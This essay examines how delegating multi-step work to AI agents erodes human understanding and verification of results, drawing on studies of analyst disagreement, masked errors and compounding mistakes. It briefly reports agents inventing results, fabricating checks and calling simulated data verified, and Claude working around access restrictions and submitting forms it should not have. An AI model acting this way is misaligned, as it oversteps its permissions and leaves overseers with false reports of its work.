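# Letting AI do the steps: what happens to human understanding of how a result was reached

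## What is handed over when AI does the steps?

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) at work increasingly state a goal and receive a finished result, such as a report, a program, a diagnosis or a proof. The steps are the intermediate choices and operations that lead from the goal to the result. Someone who writes a report herself learns where the evidence was thin and which questions she dropped, which she would not learn by receiving the same report from an AI system. Researchers in psychology, economics, computer science and AI safety study the effects of this difference, in particular whether people can still question the assumptions behind a result, see the options that the AI passed over and find the errors. Some also claim that people who rely on finished results gradually lose the competence they need to judge them.

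Suppose a city has paid for a job-training programme for unemployed adults, and the council wants to know whether it raised employment. An official in the labour office uploads the enrolment files and employment records to an AI system and asks. A few minutes later, the system reports that the programme raised employment by 8 percentage points, and adds a confident paragraph that calls the effect substantial and recommends further funding. The official supplied the goal and received the finished result, which is the figure and the paragraph. The AI took all the steps in between, including deciding whom to count as a participant, whom to compare the participants with and how long after the course to look.

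The line between goal and steps is not always clear. If the official never said whether part-time work counts as employment, the AI had to decide that too, so it set part of the goal without anyone choosing to let it.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving the AI a goal and leaving some or all of the steps to it. The official could instead have run the analysis herself and used the AI as a tool for one step, such as writing the code that matches names across two files. She would then have chosen that step, known roughly what it should produce, and probably noticed a bad match in the merged table.

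She could also have asked for a draft of the whole analysis and reworked it. The AI would then have made the choices first, and she would have come across them only where she thought to edit. A draft that reads well would have given her little reason to. Or she could have asked for a plan and approved it before anything ran. A plan would have shown her the large choices while they were still easy to change, but not those that come up only once the work is under way, such as what to do about 400 records with no date. Instead, she handed the question to an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out many steps on its own using tools such as a browser or a code editor, and got back finished work.

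These arrangements differ in more than the amount of work handed over. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task. It describes delegation along several axes, including granularity (how coarse the objective is), autonomy in pursuing the sub-tasks, and monitoring, which can be continuous, periodic or triggered by events. Two officials might hand over the same steps, with one receiving a message every time the agent discards records and the other receiving only the figure. The official who gets the messages sees far more of the process, even though both have delegated the same amount of work.

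Tomašev and colleagues also sort tasks by verifiability, the difficulty and cost of validating the outcome. Mathematical proofs and formally verified code are easy to check, so a person can delegate them without trusting the AI. Open-ended research is hard to check and calls for either an AI that has earned a lot of trust or expensive human oversight. The city's question is much closer to research, even though its answer is a single number, because nothing in the number shows whether it is right.

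Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, uses "delegation" more narrowly, for self-contained tasks that the person already understands well. Offloading such a task frees time for harder work but reduces oversight, because the person may accept the output and stop engaging with how the AI produced it. Weiss recommends reviewing at least a sample of the output. This advice assumes the user is an expert who can assess the output, and Weiss says it does not directly apply to novices or learners. The restriction is reasonable, but it excludes many of the people who now delegate, and the advice assumes that experts keep their expertise after years of delegating.

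People also gradually hand over more of the work. Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Many described giving Claude harder tasks as their trust grew. One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes, then for routes where just the last mile was unfamiliar, and finally for the daily commute. Drivers know their commute well enough to question the app's route, but this one had stopped doing so, trusting that the app had compared all the options.

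### How much people hand over now

In the same survey, delegation was still at a fairly early stage. Staff reported using Claude in 59 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of it. Some may have taken the phrase to mean no checking at all, and others a light check. Anthropic's usage records showed that delegation was increasing. Its coding agent, Claude Code, was taking about 20 actions in a row before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. The share of Claude Code use that went to design and planning had also risen from 1 to 10 percent, although engineers said they kept design work for themselves.

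Those figures describe models that are now more than a year old. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude now writes 90 percent of Claude's code, a figure from the securities filing Anthropic published in October 2026 for its stock-market listing. This need not conflict with the survey, because an engineer can let an AI write nearly every line and still choose the design and read the code it produces. The 90 percent figure measures how much of the code Claude wrote, not how much of the result anyone checked or understood.

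Agents can also complete much longer tasks than they used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with the 50 percent time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent should succeed half the time. In March, when Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their capabilities were getting harder to measure. The length of task that leading models could complete had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot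 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a pace that multiplies that length by eight in a year.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that a tenfold increase in the horizon is much easier from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

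For the person who receives the work, the 50 percent success rate matters as much as the length of the task. An agent working at its horizon fails half the time, so a person who hands over tasks of that length has to find out which half of the finished work to discard. METR can do this because a program can check the answers to most of its tasks. Work that calls for judgment is harder to score, and the models do less well at it. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff, who had the professional experience needed to judge the designs, considered none of them useful.

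### Process understanding

Process understanding is knowing which assumptions a result rests on, which alternatives the AI rejected and why, and where the result is most likely to be wrong. The official would have it if she could tell the council whom the AI compared the trainees with to get the 8 points, name another comparison it might have made, and say which of its choices she trusts least. She would not need to retrace every line of code. Process understanding comes in degrees, and a busy person may sensibly settle for knowing the two or three choices that could change the figure most.

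Process understanding is different from understanding how the model works inside, which some AI researchers study by examining the numerical activity that produces its outputs. A mayor can know a good deal about how an economist arrived at an estimate while knowing nothing about neurons, and a researcher with a perfect map of the model's circuitry would still need to ask whether the trainees' comparison group was sensible. Many models also work through a problem in visible text before they answer. Reading that text may be a quicker way to gain process understanding, depending on whether it matches the steps that produced the answer.

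Knowing that a result is correct is different from knowing how it was reached. If a statistician whom the official trusts redoes the analysis and also gets 8 points, the official has good reason to believe the figure but knows no more about how it was produced. Computer-checked mathematics is the extreme case, since a proof-checking program can confirm every inference in a proof that no human has followed. Conversely, an official who did the whole analysis by hand and can recite every assumption in it may still have the wrong figure because of a column pasted in the wrong place.

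For some purposes, a correct figure is enough. But the council will want to use the 8-point figure, perhaps to decide whether to open the course to younger applicants or copy it in another district, and whether it applies in those cases depends on the data and choices that produced it. A correct figure can also answer a slightly different question from the one the council had in mind.

The worry that machines might produce results people don't understand is much older than current AI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, discussed checkers programs that adjusted their play using records of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that such techniques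 "remove from the mind of the designer and operator an effective understanding" of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions. He argued that, to avoid disaster, human understanding of machines should develop "pari passu with the performance of the machine", or at the same pace.

Wiener reasoned that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but that criticism arriving after the machine had acted could not stop it. In his example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier. The owner lacks information, but would know what to do with it if he had it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge developed the idea that the operator's own skill might fade from lack of practice.

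### Three abilities that can come apart

These worries concern three abilities. The first is verification, which means checking whether a result is correct and does what the person intended. The second is understanding the process that produced it. The third is staying competent to judge the next result. The first two concern the current piece of work, while the third depends on what a person practises over months and years.

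A person can verify a result without understanding how it was reached. If an agent is asked for the prime factors of a very large number, anyone can multiply its answers together to see whether they give that number, without knowing how the agent found them. The engineers Anthropic interviewed looked for tasks somewhat like this, and one called Claude amazing wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". A person can also understand a method and still be unable to verify the result. Suppose the official reads a full and candid account of the method and learns that the 8-point figure depends on the assumption that, without the course, the trainees would have found work at the same rate as the comparison group. She may have no data with which to test that assumption.

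Competence can be separate from both checking a result and understanding how it was reached. An experienced labour economist may approve the figure without doing either, and still be able to analyse next month's in detail. A new recruit whom a colleague has walked through the analysis may understand this figure, and even confirm it, but be unable to analyse the next one.

Doing the steps and checking the result depend on each other over time, so deciding what to hand over involves more than sorting tasks. A security engineer at Anthropic recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a very talented junior might propose and only someone with experience would recognise as a problem. The engineer already had that experience. If such experience comes mainly from doing the steps oneself, handing them over could leave today's result unharmed but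 make people much worse at checking results some years from now. Several of the company's staff feared something like this and spoke of losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code. They trained before these tools existed, and their testimony does not measure a loss of skill.

Researchers can test verification by planting errors in AI output and counting how many of them people catch. They can test process understanding by asking participants to explain a result or name its assumptions. To test competence, they have to take the AI away and measure unassisted performance, preferably long afterwards. Even then, they mostly learn how well people do the work, which may not be the same as how well they judge it.

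## Which assumptions and alternatives disappear from view?

Most goals leave choices open, and whoever takes the steps makes them. In the city's training programme, one such choice can decide whether the course seems to have worked. Suppose 1,000 people took the course. A year later, 600 have jobs, 300 do not, and the labour office cannot reach the other 100. The office also followed a comparison group of similar people who did not take the course. It traced all of them, and 62 percent have jobs. The effect of the programme then depends on what the analyst does with the missing 100:

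| Treatment of the missing 100 | Trainees with jobs | Difference from 62% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 600 of 900 (66.7%) | +4.7 points |
| Count them as jobless | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | −2 points |
| Count as employed anyone not recorded as jobless | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | +8 points |

Each row rests on an assumption about the trainees whom the office didn't reach. Leaving them out gives the right answer if they have jobs at the same rate as those it did reach. They may not, because people who lose a job may also lose their phone, and people who find one may move away. Counting them as jobless penalises the programme for gaps in the data that the comparison group doesn't have, even though it looks cautious. A single line of code can produce the last row, which gives the 8 points that the official received.

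The programme breaks even at 62 percent, or 620 of 1,000, which means 20 of the missing 100 would need to have jobs. So the council needs to know whether more than 20 of them are working, and the official could perhaps find out by matching their names against tax records. She won't try, because she cannot tell from the figure that anyone is missing.

She would not have seen the problem from a margin of error either. For a share of 66.7 percent among 900 people, the usual 95 percent margin is about 3 points either way, and it covers only chance variation in who ended up in the data. Different ways of treating the missing 100 people can change the share by as much as 10 points.

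There are three ways to treat the missing trainees, and two options each for what counts as a job, who counts as a trainee, when to measure employment and whom to compare the trainees with. Together these choices allow 48 possible analyses, and the council receives one. The other analyses matter because the full set might include 45 that show the programme helped, or only 20, and the council would want to know which before it renewed the funding.

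### The same data, many answers

Researchers have measured how much such choices affect results by giving many analysts the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn et al. (2018) asked 29 teams (61 analysts in total) whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means equal odds for both groups. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost triple the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. The analyses used 21 different combinations of control variables, the other factors that an analysis holds constant.

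A newspaper that hired just one of these teams would have had about a two-in-three chance of reporting significant bias, and would not have learned that another competent team might have reached a different conclusion.

Larger studies have found similar disagreement. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, report that 73 teams testing one hypothesis about social policy disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative. When 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about market quality, the spread between teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within any single analysis. The finance study took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work, which explains why such studies are rare.

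AI systems have made the design easy to repeat. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran about 5,000 analyses with AI agents on three datasets: the soccer data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and chose everything else. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results or estimating the wrong quantity. The analyses that passed still disagreed. For example, their estimates ranged from negative to positive on whether people who watch more TV news have policy positions that fit their ideology more closely. The labour official left more choices open than these researchers did, because she never defined the quantity she wanted.

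The wording of the request also mattered. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents a neutral instruction, told others that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and told others to look for analyses that supported it. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instruction than under the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57 percent of runs under the most confirmation-seeking instruction and 23 percent under the neutral one, which reduced the difference in support but did not eliminate it. A council that reads "the programme raised employment" would therefore learn something from seeing what the official typed, especially if she had asked several times.

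Gao and Xiao traced the disagreement to particular choices. They gave 150 agents, all running on Claude models, ten years of trading data for one large American investment fund and had them test the six hypotheses from the finance study. For trading volume, the median estimate was growth of 5.8 percent a year, but the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95 percent of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most a quarter of a point.

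Trading in a fund can be measured in dollars or in shares, and a rising share price increases the dollar figure even when the number of shares traded stays the same. Someone who wants to know whether trading has grown could probably say which measure they mean, if asked. The choice needs no statistical training, but readers can't see it in a sentence that says only that trading grew by a certain percentage a year.

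Rerunning the same request can also change the answer. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) compared six models writing data-analysis code and found that output varied between runs with identical settings. It recommends running a task many times, with models from at least two providers. Those models wrote their code in a single attempt, without running it and correcting errors as current agents do, so the result may not fully apply to agents. But the 150 trading-data agents could run and correct their code, and they also disagreed.

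### Options that never came up

In a study with 29 teams, a reader can find the alternatives in the other teams' reports. A person who delegates to one agent has no other reports, and the agent may never have considered some of the alternatives. If the agent considered counting the missing trainees as jobless and decided against it, a log of its work might record that decision. But even a complete log would not show this alternative if the agent dropped the blank records without considering anything else.

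Gao and Xiao found that their agents explored a narrower range of methods than human teams had, and did not try some of the humans' approaches. Each family of models also consistently favored particular measures. Written peer review by other AI agents barely changed the spread of estimates, but showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, mostly because agents copied the reports. An official who gets the same figure from three copies of a model has learned less than she might think, because the copies may tend to choose the same methods.

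Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on some of its own recurring tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models scored 65 percent on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the employee standard. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. A person who works on a research plan for a week usually discards several versions and remembers why, but if an agent keeps its first version, there may be no rejected alternatives for anyone to remember.

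### What the builder of a program knows

Software, unlike a finished data analysis, has to keep working as the world around it changes. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought this made the knowledge of the people who built a program more important than the program's text. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that programmers mainly produce a theory. He used the word in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which a person has a theory of an activity when she can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

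One of his two cases concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it. Group B received the full program text, extensive design notes and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. These patches would have destroyed the design's simplicity. Members of group A saw this at once and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it useless.

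Naur's other case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since its design, and they relied almost entirely on the annotated code and their own knowledge of the system. Customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance but still regularly ran into problems that the original group cleared up easily.

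From this he concluded that a programmer with the theory can do three things that documentation cannot fully convey: explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, say why each part is as it is, and see how a new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur says a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and the death shows only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He called it strictly impossible to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and advised new teams to discard the old program text and solve the problem from scratch.

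If an agent writes the program and nobody works through it, then by this account the program is dead on the day it starts running, because no human team ever had the theory of it. Programmers have begun to use "comprehension debt" or "cognitive debt" for the resulting gap between what the code does and what anyone on the team understands about it. The names come from "technical debt", an older term for shortcuts in the code that someone will have to fix later. A good engineer can often find technical debt by reading the code, but comprehension debt can grow even when every file is tidy and every test passes. The team will have trouble when it has to change the program or explain why it did something strange.

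Naur's evidence is thin, since he offers only two cases, from his own experience or from people he knew. Programmers do take over code whose original developers have left, often slowly and with mistakes. This fits his milder remark that reviving a program's theory takes a lot of work better than his claim that it is impossible. The theory may also never be needed, as with a script that someone runs once and deletes.

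A harder question is whether the AI itself could hold the theory. Naur thought only people could, because seeing how a new demand resembles an old one depends on similarities that, like those between faces or tunes, no one can write down as rules. Computers now recognise faces and tunes quite well by learning from examples, so this argument no longer excludes machines. An agent that has just written a program can often explain, defend and change it, which is most of what Ryle's definition requires.

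Even so, an agent's theory may be of limited use to the people who own the program. Unless the agent keeps good notes, a later session has to reconstruct the design from the program text, much as group B did. If the agent does everything well, the team still depends on it to find out whether the program matches the world. In the labour office, a program might treat anyone without a recorded job end date as employed, which works until an employer changes its reporting forms. The team would then have to think to ask about a rule they would have remembered if they had written it themselves.

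### Means the person would not have chosen

Someone who states only a goal also doesn't have to approve the means. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do with that freedom. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a machine report for them and instructed it by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing example data to train it on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

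About 95 percent of the people who reported for themselves were honest. Among those who delegated, about 75 percent of the rule-writers asked for honest reports, compared with about 50 percent of those who chose training data and about 15 percent of those who set a goal on the dial. In a second experiment, 801 people could decide whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to moral discomfort. A rule-writer who wants to cheat has to write "if the roll is 1, report 6", whereas someone at the dial can ask for profit without spelling out a lie.

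The low honesty figure of 15 percent probably overstates how many people wanted to cheat. It partly reflects the design of the dial, which had seven settings and only one that counted as honest, so any compromise registered as partial cheating. A person who set the dial at random would have counted as honest about one time in seven, or 14 percent. The difference between conditions does not depend on this way of counting, because the main results held when the researchers used the reported die rolls as a continuous measure instead.

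Most people who use AI at work write to it in ordinary language, and the results were milder when participants did the same. When 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words, they classified about 25 percent of the instructions as asking for cheating, which is close to the rate among the rule-writers. There was no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from other people.

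The AI models in the study, however, overwhelmingly carried out requests for full cheating, while about half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. A human assistant who objects makes her employer think about the means again. The models were GPT-4 and others of its generation, and newer ones may refuse more often. Even the models tested cheated less when the researchers added a strongly worded prohibition specific to the task.

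In these experiments, people who set the dial to profit could guess what would follow. An agent can also choose means its user never had in mind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases with minimal real-world impact in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In one incident, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

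### People also choose without noticing

People who do their own analysis can also make choices without noticing, so the comparison so far favors them too much. If the official had worked in a spreadsheet, its average function would have skipped the blank cells, and she would have dropped the missing 100 without deciding to. The 29 soccer teams did every step themselves, and each could still report a single estimate without knowing how much it depended on their choices. Doing the work gives a person a chance to notice a choice, by seeing the blank rows or wondering why the total is 900, but many people miss it.

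After their trading study, Gao and Xiao had AI agents examine ten empirical papers from the replication files of a leading management journal. One agent listed the defensible choices behind each paper, another removed the invalid ones, a third ran the remaining analyses and a fourth reviewed the work. This produced 1,755 estimates across the ten papers. The published effects mostly kept their direction but often lost statistical significance, and for two papers, no valid analysis yielded a significant effect in the published direction. The papers rarely mentioned the choices most able to overturn their conclusions, and five included robustness claims that their own data did not support.

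A reader of a human expert's finished paper is often in much the same position as the labour official. The AI work took a few hours and cost tens of dollars per paper, whereas the human study of 164 teams took decades of combined labour. The official could ask for all 48 analyses, or for the three choices that change the figure most, and have an answer within hours. Few human analysts would have produced that at a price she could afford.

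Sometimes such a check is reassuring. Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents one human team's documented method from the soccer study and let them fill in whatever the team had left unstated. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, and none of the unstated choices changed the conclusion. A person loses little by not making such choices when they don't affect the result.

A list of alternatives can have gaps. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that when Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into a fixed set of categories, about a third of 1,120 items fit none of them, and one decision that the categories missed changed a conclusion. Gao and Xiao relied on one AI agent to propose the choices on their list and another to judge which were valid. If the model that writes the list has the same tendencies as the model that did the analysis, it may omit the same options.

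The official also has to ask about the agent's choices, and the confident paragraph that came with the 8 points gave her no reason to. An agent could record its assumptions as it works and report them without being asked. She would then read that 100 trainees were missing and that whether the effect was positive or negative depended on them. She may be better placed than the agent to judge whether those people are likely to have found work, since that depends on her city.

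## How can a result look right and hide errors?

Many of the choices an agent makes out of sight are defensible, but others are mistakes, and the finished result may look the same either way. A masked error is an error in the steps that does not show in the finished result or in the checks people run on it. It may stay hidden because a second error offsets it, because the check would come out the same with or without it, because the agent filled a gap without mentioning it, or because the agent found the right fact but didn't use it.

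### Errors that cancel

Suppose a company asks an agent what it would cost to give every customer a £5 rebate. The agent counts 1,250 customers, because 250 people appear in the database twice. It divides the month's revenue of £50,000 by 1,250 to get an average monthly bill of £40. A manager multiplies the customer count by the average bill, finds that the total matches the ledger to the pound, and approves the forecast of £6,250. The rebate costs £5,000, because the company has 1,000 customers who pay £50 each.

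The manager's check could not have failed, because the agent had derived the price from the ledger total and its own customer count, so any count would have reproduced the total. Even if the agent had obtained the price some other way, one total cannot determine two unknowns. For example, 2,000 customers at £25 and 800 at £62.50 both give £50,000. The manager needed a second fact about one of the unknowns, such as how many bank accounts had paid. The company could have relied on the wrong pair of numbers for years, because some uses would never expose the error. A 10 percent price rise, for instance, brings in an extra £5,000 whichever pair is right.

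Errors in climate models can also offset each other and leave the result looking right. How much a model warms over the twentieth century depends roughly on the forcing, which is the push that human emissions give to the planet's energy balance, multiplied by the climate sensitivity, which is how strongly temperature responds to that push. Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found that total human forcing differed by a factor of two across a wide range of models, and that the more sensitive models tended to have less of it. Much of the spread in forcing came from aerosols, airborne particles that mostly cool the planet. Models with different values for both forcing and sensitivity could therefore all reproduce the observed warming.

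Some suspected that modelling groups had picked aerosol values to fit the temperature record. Forster, Andrews and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating adjusted forcing and model spread for historical and future scenarios*, found no sign of this in the next generation of models. Sensitivity and forcing were no longer significantly related, and some models overestimated the observed warming, an error the groups would have avoided if they had been fitting the record.

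Effects also offset each other in the next generation of climate models. According to NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, the warming effect of clouds and the cooling effect of aerosols balanced each other in these models for much of the twentieth century, so the global average temperature does little to distinguish the more sensitive models from the less sensitive ones. The difference in warming between the hemispheres does distinguish them, because most of the aerosols were in the north and the difference therefore gives further evidence about how strong their cooling effect was.

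Such an offset can arise without tuning. In *Radiative and Precipitation Processes Make it Easier to Match the Temperature Record*, Song, Werapitiya and colleagues ran one atmosphere model with more than 200 combinations of settings that nobody had fitted to past temperatures. The offset still emerged because the way clouds turn water into rain affects both quantities. They then sampled pairs of values in a much simpler climate model. When the two effects offset each other, 42 percent of runs matched the temperature record, compared with 28 percent when they were unrelated and 24 percent when they were correlated the other way. A match with the record is therefore weaker evidence when the errors share a cause.

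None of this undermines the finding that the climate is changing. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's climate science panel, notes that detection studies rescale each model's response to fit the observations, so an error in the size of the response should not matter if its pattern over space and time is right. The problem is with forecasts, because if aerosol pollution falls while greenhouse gases keep rising, the two effects stop offsetting each other, and models that gave similar results for the past will diverge in their projections.

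### Checks that cannot register the error

Suppose the labour office's agent sorts the employment records by date, leaves the enrolment file in its old order and joins the two line by line. Nearly every trainee now has someone else's job record. The official checks that the table has 1,000 rows and shows 600 people in work. Both numbers are right, because matching records to the wrong people doesn't change the totals.

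The error matters once the council asks about younger applicants. Suppose 180 of the 400 trainees under 30 have jobs (45 percent), and 420 of the 600 older ones (70 percent). In the shuffled table both groups come out near 60 percent, so the council sees no difference by age. The official missed the error because the numbers checked don't depend on which data belong to which trainee, not because a second error offset the first. Software tests have the same weakness when none of them covers the case that goes wrong, and researchers have used such silent defects to measure how well people check code.

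Adding a second AI as a checker doesn't necessarily help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, and 44 included a check that gave the wrong verdict. Some checkers repeated the worker's wrong decision from the same inputs. Others approved a solution to the wrong task because the agent in charge had passed on a garbled version of the question.

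### Gaps that the agent fills

In 26 percent of the failed runs, the trouble began when an agent made up a fact, a search result or a check it had never carried out. Agents also gave tools placeholder text instead of real information, such as a dummy key for Google Maps, and the tools reported success. In one run, an agent responsible for verification noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Anyone who received that list would have seen names and distances in the usual format, with no blank column to make them question it.

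The software around the agents can also fill in a missing answer. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter cut off the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Wang and colleagues found this with a plain text search, so it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the transcripts. In 21 of the 25, the people who originally labelled the runs had blamed an agent other than the coordinator.

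A default may also be ordinary, like the line of code that counted the missing trainees as employed and so produced the labour office's 8 points.

### Facts that the agent finds and does not use

If an investor asks an AI about a company's debts and it finds the right clause deep in the annual report, she will reasonably assume that its recommendation takes the clause into account. Liu and Liu (2026) tested that assumption in *Reading Is Not Using*. For each of 12 American companies, they wrote a paragraph disclosing a specific risk, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaching, and put it into a condensed annual report. They measured how much the paragraph changed the model's leaning towards selling, compared with the average for five neutral paragraphs of the same length. Then they padded the document from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read)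 with accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company.

In the shortest document, the risk raised the probability of a sell recommendation by 3.2 percentage points. The effect fell to 0.5 points at 8,000 tokens, 0.1 at 32,000 and 0.4 at 128,000. At the two longest lengths, it was no larger than the effect of inserting an irrelevant paragraph. But when the researchers separately asked the model about the risk described in the document, it answered correctly for all 12 companies at every length. Liu and Liu call this difference the retrieval–integration gap.

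Each risk also came in seven versions, from nearly harmless to near default. The model's responses to the mildest and worst versions differed by 23 points in the shortest documents but only 4 in the longest. It still put pairs of risks in the right order 79 percent of the time in the longest documents, down from 93 percent in the shortest. An investor using such a model might get a recommendation that leans the right way but treats near-bankruptcy as a minor concern.

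The main model in these tests was small, and nobody deploys it in that form. The largest open model that Liu and Liu tried did better, with an effect of 10.5 points in the short document and 3.4 in the longest. A commercial model raised its estimate of default risk by 6.1 points in the short document and 3.2 in the longest, but the test covered only 12 companies, so the difference could be chance. They did not test the strongest models from Anthropic or OpenAI. The gap in those models may be smaller or appear only in longer documents.

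The result also held for risks that companies had disclosed themselves. In 20 real annual reports, removing the disclosure from a short excerpt shifted the largest open model's judgment by 3.7 points, which was borderline statistically significant. Removing it from the full report had no measurable effect, though the model could find the disclosure in all 20 reports.

How the work was organised greatly affected how much the risk influenced the model's decision. One way to handle a long document is to have the model take notes on each part and decide from the notes. In Liu and Liu's version, the risk had no influence even in the shortest document, because the notes recorded revenue and cash figures but left out the risk in all 24 cases. Letting the commercial model reason for longer didn't restore the influence in long documents. It was restored when the model was asked to state the facts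 about the risk and its answer was placed just before the investment question, with the full document still available. This raised the effect at 128,000 tokens to 8.5 points.

That remedy works only if someone already knows which risk to ask about. It may also overcorrect, since 8.5 points is more than twice the original effect in a short document and nobody knows how much such a risk should count. A correct quotation is a poor test of whether the clause affected the recommendation. The investor would learn more by deleting the clause and asking for the recommendation again.

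### The arithmetic of long chains

Longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong. If an agent takes 20 steps, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. For 100 steps, it is about 37 percent.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the chance of a flawless run as p^t, for t steps that each succeed with probability p. That chance falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps at 99 percent reliability and 138 at 99.5 percent. Halving the error rate, here a gain of only half a percentage point in reliability, therefore doubles the length of task an agent can manage. The formula assumes that steps are independent and equally reliable, and that the agent never corrects itself. It suits a proof, where one wrong step can invalidate the result, better than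 a report in which some errors do no harm. In October 2026, for example, a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematics manuscripts.

Errors in different steps are often not independent, because they have common causes. An agent that misreads the question may get a dozen steps wrong for that one reason. Suppose a run has 20 steps and each step is right in 99 percent of runs. The share of runs with no errors can then be anywhere from 80 percent, if no two errors fall in the same run, to 99 percent, if all the errors fall in the same runs. The 82 percent expected from independent errors is therefore close to the worst case.

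If an agent notices and repairs half its errors as it goes, its effective reliability rises from 99 to 99.5 percent per step, and the share of 20-step runs that end with every step right rises from 82 to 90 percent. Contamination, where one error causes others, does not change the 82 percent if each step is 99 percent reliable when everything before it was right, because a run with an early error is already among the 18 percent that fail. Contamination does add errors to the failed runs and make them harder to repair.

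Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors led to later ones even in a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most models got the first step almost perfectly right, yet even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, ordinary models made more new mistakes at turn 100, and larger ones were still susceptible. These models still got worse as the planted errors increased when they were prompted to reason in text. Models trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

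Reasoning models are far more reliable than 99 percent on steps as simple as addition. GPT-5, released in 2025, could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn and be right at least 80 percent of the time. At a constant error rate, that is about one mistake in 10,000 additions. This result doesn't cover steps that call for judgment, and nobody has a comparable figure for them.

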